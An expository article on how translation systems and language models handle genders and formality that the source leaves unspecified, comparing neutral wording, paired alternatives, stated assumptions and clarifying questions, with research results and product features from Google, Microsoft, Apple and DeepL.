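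Better technique can remove some of this awkwardness. Llama 3.1 70B used *persona* repeatedly, whereas a skilled translator would use words like *felice* where possible and longer phrases only when necessary. But skill doesn't help if the language has no suitable phrase. A sensible rule would be to use neutral wording when it is natural and keeps the important details, and otherwise to choose another response.

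There is less evidence from readers than from experts. In *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023), participants wanted to choose the type of gender-fair language used in translations into German. They also preferred to combine neutral wording with forms that make several genders visible, so that less information is lost. They thought the right choice depended on the context, the purpose and the people addressed. No single neutral style would meet all these preferences.

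Neutral wording also doesn't guarantee that readers will imagine men and women equally often. In the celebrity-naming experiment by Brohmer and colleagues, it had a much smaller effect than forms that make women visible. People who want to counteract readers' assumptions therefore have a reason to prefer those forms. But neutral wording is still more faithful for a translator who wants to leave gender unspecified, as the source does, because readers who assume a man are adding something that isn't in the translation.

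Another objection is that neutral wording can erase a gender that the source states. One mGeNTE sentence begins "It is true that we women are those who suffer most in war zones". The test includes neutral versions of such sentences for comparison, and one Italian translator replaced "we women" with *noi esseri umani* ("we human beings"), which removes the point of the sentence. This is a decisive objection to making every translation neutral, but not to using neutral wording only when the source doesn't state a gender. The models in the mGeNTE study rarely erased a stated gender, though they were explicitly instructed to keep it.

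The hardest objection to answer is that some choices have no neutral wording. A French form can avoid both *tu* and *vous* by using an infinitive, as in *Envoyer le formulaire* ("Send the form"). But a natural French translation of "Are you coming tomorrow?" has to be *Tu viens demain ?* or *Vous venez demain ?* Spanish speakers can leave out the pronoun, but the verb ending still shows whether they are being formal. Even when an impersonal phrase is available, it has its own tone. An infinitive suits a tax form but would sound cold in a message to a friend, so a translator who uses one to avoid the pronoun is still deciding how to treat the reader.

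## The case for giving alternatives or stating the assumption

French has no neutral way to ask "Are you coming tomorrow?", so the question takes *tu* for a friend and *vous* for a customer. A model can write both versions and let the user, who knows who the message is for, copy the right one.

Users often know what their text leaves out, such as the gender of a worker they hired. If the model gives one version with *un trabajador* and one with *una trabajadora*, the employer only has to pick, and both versions keep the word for "worker". The model can provide both translations without waiting for the user to respond. If all 1,000 employers in the earlier example pick correctly, none of the translations they choose will get the worker's gender wrong.

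Alternatives also help users who can't know the answer. Suppose a tenant asks a model to translate a Turkish letter from the landlord about a plumber. If the model gives both "He will come on Friday" and "She will come on Friday," the tenant can see that the letter doesn't specify the plumber's gender.

### From one translation to two

Google Translate used to give a single translation, so the Turkish *O bir doktor* became "He is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse became "She is a nurse". In December 2018 it began to show both a feminine and a masculine version for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for whole sentences translated from Turkish into English.

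Johnson (2018) describes the method for Turkish in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*. A classifier picked out the sentences that left a person's gender open, which were about 10% of queries. It couldn't just look for the pronoun *o*, because Turkish speakers can omit it, as in *Biliyor mu?* ("Does he know?" or "Does she know?"). The translation model then produced a version for each gender. A final check rejected the pair if the two differed in anything besides gender, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other, and the user then saw only the default translation.

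Such a strict check is justified because the alternatives would introduce a bias of their own if feminine versions were regularly more hesitant or less formal than masculine ones. But the model wrote the two versions separately, so their wording often differed, and only around 60% of eligible sentences got a pair.

In *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, Johnson (2020) presents a method that avoids this problem. The system translates the sentence once. If the translation has a gender that the source lacks, a second model rewrites it with the other gender, and the system checks that nothing else has changed. On Google's measure, unsupported gender choices in translations from Turkish fell by 95%, compared with 60% under the 2018 method. When the system showed both translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time. Google also extended the new method to Finnish,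 Hungarian and Persian.

### What the main services offer in 2026

Google Translate still shows pairs of complete translations that differ by gender, for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. In February 2026, Google added alternatives written by its Gemini model for idioms and colloquial phrases, starting in the United States and India. Each alternative comes with tips on when to use it, so users can now compare tone as well as gender (Sheets, 2026, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*).

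In March 2023, Bing Translator introduced feminine and masculine versions of translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian. Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) gives the example "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby". The word "her" shows that the lawyer is a woman, so only the driver's gender is unspecified.

Apple's Translate app lets users choose the gender of each person separately when they translate from English into Spanish, French or Portuguese. The feature arrived with iOS 17, according to Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity*.

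DeepL's translator lets users click on a word to see alternatives, except in translated files. But users have to suspect a word is wrong before they click on it, which is difficult in a language they can't read. DeepL's Clarify feature asks users about unclear points such as gender, but DeepL lists only English and German for it.

Because coverage is so uneven, users who see only one translation can't tell whether the source specifies the person's gender or the service doesn't offer alternatives for that language or sentence.

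### The counting problem

Two versions are enough when a sentence mentions one person of unknown gender, but "The secretary was angry with the boss" mentions two, which makes four combinations possible. A service that makes everyone masculine in one version and everyone feminine in the other can't produce a female secretary with a male boss, or the reverse.

Each additional person doubles the number of gender combinations, so *k* people give 2^*k* versions. Four people give 16 and ten give 1,024. An all-masculine and an all-feminine version cover half the combinations for two people but only an eighth for four.

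Other forced choices also multiply the number of versions. Translating "I am glad that you agree" into French requires choosing between *content* and *contente* for the speaker and between *tu* and *vous* for the listener, which makes four versions even though only the speaker's gender is in question. Adding a neutral form for each person would raise the total from 2^*k* to 3^*k*, or 81 versions for four people.

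### One translation with paired forms

Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, avoid writing out every version. Their method, which Apple uses in its app, works as follows:

1. The model translates the sentence once, giving both forms wherever the wording depends on the gender of someone whose gender is open: **(El secretario / La secretaria)** estaba **(enojado / enojada)** con **(el jefe / la jefa)**.
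2. It links each pair to the English word for the person concerned. *El secretario / La secretaria* and *enojado / enojada* belong to "secretary", while *el jefe / la jefa* belongs to "boss".
3. The user chooses a gender for each person, and the software selects the matching form from every pair linked to that person.

*Enojado* ("angry") has to change together with *el secretario*, because it describes the secretary. The boss's gender has no effect on either. If the software chose from the three pairs independently, it could produce eight sentences, and half of them would be ungrammatical, such as *El secretario estaba enojada con el jefe*. The links leave the four correct ones:

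| Secretary | Boss | Spanish translation |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | *El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe* |
| Man | Woman | *El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa* |
| Woman | Man | *La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe* |
| Woman | Woman | *La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa* |

This solves the counting problem because each new person adds a few pairs to the sentence instead of doubling the number of sentences. The model also has to recognise when no pair is needed. For example, "She is a boss" should produce only *Ella es una jefa*.

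During training, the model learns to write each pair as a masculine form followed by a feminine one, with special markers around and between them. It learns the links through its attention weights. Training minimises the quantity

*L* = *L*(translation) − (λ/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words. In the second, *n* is the number of pairs, and *pᵢ* is the share of attention that one part of the model gives to the correct English word when the model writes the marker in the middle of pair *i*. If that share is 100%, the logarithm is 0 and there is no extra penalty. The penalty grows as the share shrinks. The setting λ determines how much the links count compared with the translation.

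### How well the method works

Hardly any training data of this kind existed. The researchers prepared about 50,000 sentence pairs with paired forms for each of German, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian. They could not release their human annotations for legal and proprietary reasons, so they trained an automatic system on those annotations and used it to create the public data.

The same system can convert an ordinary translation into one with paired forms. It finds the people whose gender is unspecified, rewrites the translation once with them all masculine and once with them all feminine, merges the two versions and adds the links. The researchers applied this to all their ordinary training text.

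The table shows how the resulting model performed. Precision is the share of sentences given alternatives that needed them, and recall is the share of sentences needing alternatives that got them. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference, from 0 to 100. The last column shows the change in BLEU on general text compared with a model that gave no alternatives.

| Target language | Precision | Recall | Pairs linked to the right person | Change in BLEU |
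|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 94.2% | 0.0 |
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 0.0 |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 92.5% | −0.5 |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.2% | −0.5 |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 91.0% | −0.7 |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 94.6% | −0.3 |

General quality drops only slightly. The Italian result is also encouraging, because the researchers started with no Italian data that had paired forms. The Russian result is clearly the weakest.

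The precision figures need some care because most test sentences required alternatives (972 of 1,407 for Spanish). The published scores imply that the model also gave alternatives for roughly one in eight of the remaining sentences, which needed only one version. Many of those sentences were included to provoke this mistake, so it should be rarer in ordinary text.

The paired forms themselves matched the reference less often, at 62.4% for Spanish. When the researchers' conversion system added the pairs to the reference translation instead, 88.1% matched, so much of the shortfall probably comes from translations that use different but acceptable words.

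A general language model can also write the variants with suitable instructions. Garg and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 six examples, and it did about as well as their specialised system in most languages. In Russian, however, it found only 58.2% of the sentences that needed alternatives, while the specialised system found 89.3%. *FairQE* (2026), a system for judging translation quality, also uses a language model to write gender variants. It tells the model not to paraphrase and to change only words that express gender, much like Google's check in 2018.

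### Stating the assumption

A shorter option is to give one version with a note, as a translator might in a footnote. For "I hired a worker", the model could write *Contraté a un trabajador* and add, "This assumes the worker is a man. For a woman, it would be *una trabajadora*."

Notes also avoid the counting problem, because *k* people need only *k* assumptions. The note "I have assumed that the secretary is a woman and the boss is a man" covers the sentence above. In a long contract, one note about the tenant's gender can cover forty mentions of the tenant.

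A good note identifies the assumption and the words that would change if it were wrong. Google Translate sometimes shows the message "Gender-specific translations are limited", which identifies neither. According to Google, this can mean that it has a translation for only one gender where several are possible. Users learn that the translation may contain a gender the source doesn't support, but the message doesn't identify the person it was assigned to.

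A note is enough when one reading is much more likely than the others, a mistake would be easy to correct, and the person who sees the note decides what happens to the translation. An employer writing to a friend can read the note, change two words if necessary and send the message. A note isn't enough for a witness statement in a sex discrimination case if the tribunal will receive the statement without it.

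Notes are easily lost in other settings:

- Subtitles have little room and disappear after a few seconds. A viewer can't read a note about the worker's gender and follow the film as well.
- In spoken translation, a note interrupts the conversation. Google began rolling out a new live translation model for headphones on 2 December 2026, in more than 70 languages, according to KBY Technologies' *Gemini 4 Live Translate Arrives in Google Translate*. If the voice said "he or she", listeners might think the speaker was unsure, a risk that court interpreters also have to avoid. A screen could show the note instead. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's latest upgrade makes talking across languages easier*, found that Google's voice assistant displays captions as it translates, but a note there helps only people who are looking at their phones.
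- When users paste a translation into an email, the note usually stays behind. They have had a chance to correct the mistake, but the recipient will see only *un trabajador*. If a program does the copying, it may paste the note into the finished text too.

### Objections

Alternatives can clutter the output. Two versions of a short sentence are easy to compare, but with two versions of a ten-page report, readers would have to search for the thirty words that differ. Apple's interface avoids this by highlighting the gendered words within a single translation, and users who don't care about them can ignore the highlights. MacStories' *Is Apple’s Translate App Still Getting Lost in Translation?* describes tapping a highlighted word to switch its gender.

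Repetition also causes clutter. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* reports that the developers grouped Clarify's questions to limit how often it asked whether the same lawyer was a man or a woman. A model that gives alternatives should likewise offer one choice for each person in the document.

Users who can't read the target language can still choose between translations if they understand the labels. For gender, the choice depends on what they know about the worker. The example in Microsoft's *Bing Search* labels the two Spanish sentences "feminine" and "masculine", but "if the lawyer is a woman" would be clearer, since a word's grammatical gender doesn't always match the person's. For tone, the label also has to explain the custom, because an English speaker may know that a letter is for a landlord without knowing whether French tenants would use *vous*.

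Offering exactly two genders excludes people who are neither men nor women. In 2018 Johnson said Google planned to address non-binary gender, but Google still describes only feminine and masculine pairs. Apple lists neutral forms and non-binary identities among the problems it has yet to solve. For "I hired a worker", a model could add *Contraté a una persona* as a third option. This won't work for every sentence, and a third option makes the number of combinations grow even faster when a sentence mentions several people. But Garg and colleagues think their method could include neutral forms if suitable data were available.

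Some programs accept only one translation, so their developers have to choose in advance. Microsoft's translation service, Azure Translator, lets them request a female, male or neutral version, or several versions at once. Microsoft announced in *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) that this setting became generally available for translation by language models in June 2026.

According to Microsoft's documentation for the preview version, *Translate (2025-10-01-preview)*, the service may choose a gender at random if the source is neutral, the developer specifies no gender and the target language has no neutral term. In one sample response, the same doctor is *la médica* (feminine) in Spanish and *der Arzt* (masculine) in German. If the developer specifies "female", the translation should be feminine even when the source is about a man. The setting is therefore useful for a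 message about one person whose gender is in the company's records, but risky for a text about several people.

### What users do with alternatives

Very little published evidence shows whether people pick the right version. Garg and colleagues evaluated their translations automatically, and Google's figures measure its system's output. DeepL reports that Clarify gives customers more confidence, especially those who have nobody to check a translation, but this is a company's account of its own product, and greater confidence doesn't show that customers choose correctly.

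The order of the versions matters if some users copy whichever comes first. Google sorts its versions alphabetically by label, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine". Suppose a share *s* of the 1,000 employers copy the first version without looking and the rest choose correctly. Of the 1,000 workers, 300 are women, so putting the masculine first leads to 300*s* errors on average, and putting the feminine first leads to 700*s*. If 20% of employers copy without looking, that makes 60 errors with the masculine first and 140 with the feminine first, compared with 300 if the model always uses the masculine and gives no alternatives. With the feminine first, giving alternatives produces more errors than always using the masculine only if more than about 43% of employers copy without looking.

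## The case for asking

An employer who is given two translations and copies the first without comparing them may send the wrong one. A clarifying question is harder to skip because the model waits for the answer before it finishes the translation. If the employer replies "a woman", the model gives only *Contraté a una trabajadora*.

People who favour asking point out that the user usually has the missing information and the model doesn't. "I hired a worker" doesn't indicate the worker's sex, so even a model with perfect Spanish and complete employment statistics would have to guess which Spanish form to use, while the employer could answer in a second.

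One answer can also settle many choices. In a ten-page employment contract, the worker's sex affects articles, adjectives and pronouns on every page, and the same answer will apply next week when the employer needs a letter to the same person. A text about *k* people needs at most *k* questions about gender, so asking avoids the counting problem. Users can also give answers that the model didn't expect, for example that the worker is non-binary, or that "worker" here means an electrician.

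### Deciding, asking and using the answer

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) splits clarification into deciding whether to ask, choosing the question and using the answer. A mistake at any step wastes the user's time. The model may ask about something the context already reveals, ask about a detail that doesn't affect the output, or fail to apply a good answer.

One of their tests was translating short, deliberately ambiguous sentences from English into French. In "There, on the trunk", for example, the trunk could be part of a car or a large chest. Each sentence had two French translations, and a model was right if it gave the intended one the higher probability. Without further information, every model scored exactly 50%, because each translation was the intended one half of the time.

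With a question and its answer added, GPT-3 scored 85.8%. Four versions of Llama 2 scored between 40.9% and 46.6%, worse than with no answer. Zhang and Choi blame the small amount of multilingual text in Llama 2's training. These models are long out of date, but models can still have trouble using the answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck when models answer questions over several turns.

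GPT-3.5, not GPT-3, wrote the questions, and it was given both French translations to work from. The 85.8% therefore measures only the last of the three steps.

For the first step, Zhang and Choi proposed a method called Intent-Sim. The model writes a question and then answers it ten times, as if it were the user. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the method measures how evenly they are spread with the entropy

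*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. For the trunk, six answers were about a car and four about a chest, which gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. If all ten answers had agreed, the entropy would have been 0 and there would have been no reason to ask.

The method has an obvious weakness when the missing detail is gender. If the model produces a male reading nine times out of ten, the entropy falls to 0.47, so the model is less likely to ask about the occupations where its stereotype is strongest. Intent-Sim also did poorly on the translation test. When GPT-3 could ask about 30% of the sentences, it gained 24% of the improvement available from asking about all of them, compared with an expected 30% from choosing sentences at random. Prompting GPT-3 to judge whether it needed a follow-up question gained 37%. Intent-Sim was the best method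 in four of the five other combinations of model and task.

### One model asks and another answers

In *Interactive-Chain-Prompting*, Pilault, Garcia and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM model play both the translator and the user. The translator read an English sentence and asked about something unclear in it. The user model, which also had the surrounding text, answered. The translator was then given the question and answer and wrote the translation.

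The test covered five kinds of ambiguity and four target languages: Spanish, French, German and Japanese. The table shows the Spanish results. For words with several meanings, it shows how often the right Spanish word was among the model's first three suggestions. The other rows show how often the translation had the right formality or gender.

| What the English leaves open | No extra information | Surrounding text given | Question and answer |
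|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal "you" | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| What "it" refers to | 63% | 68% | 77% |
| Which meaning of a word | 33% | 40% | 46% |
| Gender of a person with a neutral name | 59% | 66% | 76% |
| Gender of a person in a given occupation | 59% | 69% | 70% |

Asking helped in every row. Across the four languages, it improved results for the gender of "it" by 7 to 14 percentage points and for formality by 5 to 9, compared with translating without extra information. The translator's worked examples covered only the first three kinds of ambiguity, so it had to work out for itself what to ask about names and occupations.

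More surprisingly, asking also did better than giving the translator the surrounding text. A translator with the text had the same facts but had to notice which ones mattered, while the question and answer identified the relevant one. Part of the gain therefore comes from dividing the task into steps. A model that already has the relevant context could get this benefit without interrupting the user by first writing the question and then answering it from the document.

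These results come from the largest version of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In the 62-billion version, asking gave a clear benefit only for words with several meanings, and in the 8-billion version, plain translation was best for formality and "it". The percentages are mainly of historical interest, since current models are far more capable.

### What simulated users leave out

Pilault and colleagues examined samples in which asking the user did no better than using the surrounding text. For formality and "it", most of the errors came from wrong answers by the simulated user. Real users might have answered those questions better, but they would have had other difficulties. One worked example asks whether "about" is an adverb meaning "approximately" or a preposition meaning "regarding". The simulated user answers this easily, but many people would struggle with it even though they know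 what they meant.

A simulated user also replies to every question, while real users may ignore one, answer a different one or give up on the translation. An experiment with a simulated user can show that the right answer improves the translation, but not how often people will provide it.

Translation research from 2025 and 2026 has done little to fill this gap. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), people decided whether machine translations into Spanish were good enough to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. The experiment compared four kinds of feedback on finished translations, so it didn't test questions asked before translating.

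*DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (The Star, 2025) describes the March 2025 launch of Clarify, a DeepL feature that asks real users questions about their translations. DeepL's language experts collected examples of questions worth asking. Many were about gender, and others were about formality and words with several meanings, a list much like Pilault and colleagues'. Clarify can also ask whether a date should begin with the day or the month. The first prototypes took 20 seconds to produce questions, and the released version takes about two. DeepL's account gives no figures on how often users answer or how much their answers improve the translation.

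### Why training favours answers

Chat models rarely ask clarifying questions, and Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that the usual training is responsible (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, 2024). Developers have raters rank several possible replies to a conversation, then train the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. If a user wants "I hired a worker" translated, one reply might be a complete translation and another might be a question about whether the worker is a man or a woman. Raters may prefer the translation because it looks finished and the question hasn't achieved anything yet. A rater who pictures a man may not notice that the translation contains a guess.

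Their solution is to let the conversation continue before anyone ranks the replies. Each rater answers the question, sees what the model does with the answer, and only then compares the results. The score for a reply is

score = (1/*k*) Σ *mᵢ*

where *k* is the number of raters and *mᵢ* is 1 if rater *i* ends up with the intended result and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the raters are the 1,000 employers, of whom 700 hired men and 300 hired women. If they all take *trabajador* to mean a man, the masculine translation scores 0.7. The question scores 1, provided the model uses every answer correctly, so training favours the question. If all 1,000 had hired men, both replies would score 1. Zhang and colleagues break such ties in favour of the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Apart from that, the rule does not penalise questions, so asking would score higher even if it helped only one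 employer in 1,000 and bothered the other 999.

They tested the method on factual questions, many of them ambiguous, with simulated users instead of human raters. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which account for both wrong and missing answers. The last two columns are for models that always ask a question first. Training ranked one model's questions by the scores of a separate model that had learned to compare single replies, and the other's by the results of the later turns.

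| Model | Answers directly | Asks, trained on single replies | Asks, trained on later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging questions by their results was clearly better. This supports one part of the explanation, that ratings of single replies are a poor guide to which questions are useful. It doesn't test the other part, that human raters prefer answers over questions.

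Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with ambiguity, because asking also raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with only one reading. The simulated users knew the correct answer, so their replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers excluded any that stated the answer. Deciding when to ask remained difficult. When the models could choose, they asked 56% to 61% of the time and scored only 24.3 to 29.1.

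### Rewarding questions for what they recover

A method from October 2026 measures the value of questions more directly. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about requests for images:

1. Another model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate details, hides between one and 15 of them and turns the rest into an ordinary request.
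2. Qwen3-8B puts questions to a simulated user that has the full description but volunteers nothing.
3. It writes a new description, and its reward is the share of the hidden details that this description contains.

The model is rewarded for a question only if the answer appears in the output. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better.

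The researchers then tested the model on 76 people in a study they had registered in advance. The participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered as many questions as they wanted, up to 15. These are the averages per image:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
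| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Increase in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although the questions and answers were longer. The images also improved more, but the gains are small on a scale where 1 means a perfect match, and the study didn't measure whether participants preferred the results. Participants could look at the photograph while answering, so they always had the information. An employer asked about a worker is in much the same position, but a tenant asked about a foreign landlord's letter may not know the answer.

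The study concerns images, but translation involves similar choices. A picture of "a nurse at a desk" has to show details that the request leaves out, and the person who wants it can often supply them. Similar training also works for software. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for well-placed requests for help improved both its questions and its success at the tasks, and that the gains carried over to a different type of task.

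### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Programming offers firmer evidence, because tests can show whether the finished software works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 descriptions of real software problems and had GPT-4o write shorter versions that left out many details. AI agents tried to fix the problems with the short version alone, with the short version and a simulated user to question, or with the full description. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

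The researchers had to make asking compulsory to get these results, because the models almost never asked on their own. In a separate test, one of the strongest, Qwen 3 Coder, asked no questions even when told that they were critical to success. Models show the same tendency in ordinary conversation. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that ten models tended to answer too early, and *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely ask even when they recognise an ambiguity.

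The agents also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first, then asked roughly four questions about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six when it had to ask, and learned only slightly more. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that a user wouldn't know. A translation model could make the same mistake by asking "Should the noun be masculine or feminine?" instead of "Was the worker a man or a woman?"

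Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested current models on 100 tasks adapted from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agents had to build new software from an incomplete request and could question a simulated client only before they started. Two of the models also did the tasks without any questions and with the full requirements:

| Model | No questions | Questions before starting | Full requirements |
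|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

A task counted as passed only if it passed every test. Without asking questions, the agents nearly always failed. Asking closed 62% of the gap between the pass rates without questions and with full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask, passing 67% of tasks. Agents sometimes misunderstood what the client told them and, depending on the model, later misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

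Here too the client was a model, and another model checked each reply before the agent saw it, so the answers were probably clearer than a real client's. But the records of the original jobs contain real conversations, and where clients added requirements after their first request, on average 69% of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Asking early therefore seems realistic. It also suits translation, since every later choice about the worker depends on the first.

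These results show that questions can be very valuable when the missing information is essential, but not that agents will ask about a forced choice in a translation. An agent that leaves out a software requirement fails a test, but *trabajador* is fluent Spanish whether the worker is a man or a woman. If developers reward only what their tests can measure, agents will learn to ask about missing software requirements but will keep guessing the worker's gender.

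### People often guess

The main evidence against frequent questions comes from human conversation. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 typed dialogues from a Minecraft-like building game. In the game, an architect who can see the target structure but can't build instructs a builder, who places coloured blocks.

The dialogues contained 40 annotated cases in which a word or phrase could refer to more than one thing. Builders almost never asked about them, but acted on an assumption and corrected the result if necessary. Many of the ambiguities were harmless, as when an architect said "that's perfect" without specifying what "that" was. But one builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to move a block, and another had to rebuild a lot after misinterpreting "the same thing on the other side".

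Language models asked about such phrases more often than the human builders did. Of the 16 cases that concerned objects in the game, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five, while the human builders asked about none. The numbers are small, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the builder models' instructions required them to ask whenever something might be unclear.

The same dialogues contain 182 clarification questions, typically about details of the task, so people don't simply prefer guessing. When an architect asked for two more blocks without naming a colour, the builder replied "what color blocks?" The builder faced a forced choice, because every block in the game has a colour and the instruction didn't give one. The case of the hired worker is more like the missing colour than like "that's perfect".

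Builders also tended to place the blocks and then ask "like that?", a habit the models in the study didn't share. This is efficient when the other person can see the result and a mistake is easy to undo. A model would lose little by doing the same for an employer who can read the Spanish translation and check it. But if the employer doesn't read Spanish, they can't tell from *Contraté a un trabajador* that the model has made the worker a man. Asking "I assumed the worker is a man. Is that right?" would let them check the guess in English.

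Even that comes too late if the translation goes straight to somebody else, as in a live conversation or in court, where interpreters have to ask first.

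## Whether models can tell that information is missing

The sentence "I hired a worker" doesn't give the worker's sex. A model translating it into Spanish must notice this before it can ask about the worker's sex, offer both nouns or look for neutral wording. But if the model writes *trabajador* by default unless something points to *trabajadora*, it produces the same translation whether or not it notices the gap. Anyone who doubts that models can notice missing information therefore has a reason to prefer a well-chosen default.

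A model may miss a gap and guess, or it may see a gap where the source is clear. If an employer writes "I hired a worker. She starts on Monday" and the model still asks whether the worker is a man or a woman, the employer will wonder whether it read the message.

Missing information is probably harder to notice than ambiguous wording. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its words, while a missing detail leaves no trace there. For example, a model can find several dictionary meanings for the word "trunk", but nothing in "I hired a worker" signals that the worker's gender is missing until someone starts translating the sentence into Spanish.

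### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

*Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models on 1,000 questions drawn at random from AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions labeled for ambiguity. The labels marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as having a single reading. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because each film version has a different answer. The models responded to the questions and, in a separate task, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Another model then checked whether each response in the first task contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

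Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When they simply had to answer, seven of the ten gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 called 75.5% of these questions ambiguous when asked to judge them, but asked for clarification on only 0.3% when answering.

A recognition rate of 75.5% means little if the model also flags clear questions as missing information, as GPT-4.1 often did. The table shows the results for six of the models.

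| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 |

A model that flagged questions at random would have a difference of about zero. Qwen2.5 14B came close, since it labeled nearly 70% of all the questions ambiguous. The ten models' average difference is about 12 points, so they can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones to some extent, but much less well than their recognition rates suggest. GPT-4.1 labeled 52% of questions ambiguous even after they had been rewritten to have only one reading.

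False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where gaps are less common. In Google's Turkish data, about 10% of queries left a person's gender open. If 100 of every 1,000 requests contain a gap, a model with GPT-4.1's detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 76 of them and raise about 466 false alarms. If it asked a question each time it detected a gap, about six in seven of its questions would be needless. Training such a model to act on its judgement would therefore make it ask more questions without making the questions much better.

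The models rarely asked for clarification, and when they did, the question was not always ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective, asking about 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the clear ones.

The models asked for clarification even less often when the researchers added Wikipedia passages on the topic. Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. In the judging task, GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms with the passages, but it recognised only 62.4% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80.3%. Models seem to treat relevant text as a sign that a question has an answer, without checking whether the text shows what the user meant. This is awkward for translation. A model should search the whole document for the worker's sex, but a long contract that never mentions it may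 make the gap easier to overlook.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the contrast between knowing and asking. In the first task, the models were told to answer, which discourages questions. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What Is a Clarification?* that some of AmbigQA's labels are wrong. For example, AmbigQA labels "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous, although "latest" allows only one answer at a time.

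### Newer models

Most of those models were already old when the results appeared in May 2026. Newer ones are better at asking for missing information when instructed to, but they still miss many gaps.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on office tasks. In one task, the user wants to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. All the models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they acted before asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases. The rate ranged from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2.

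Needless questions were fairly rare, at 2.6% to 17.3% of the clear tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, so part of its success came from asking more often. Still, it held back on 80% of ambiguous tasks and asked needlessly on 17% of clear ones, which is far more selective than GPT-4.1's judgements were, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

The models did worst when the ambiguity was in connected material. They acted too early in 76% of the ambiguous tasks that involved an email thread, a series of meetings or linked tickets, compared with 11% when the item stood alone. Finding a worker's sex in a long contract is more like the tasks with connected material, since the evidence could be anywhere in the text.

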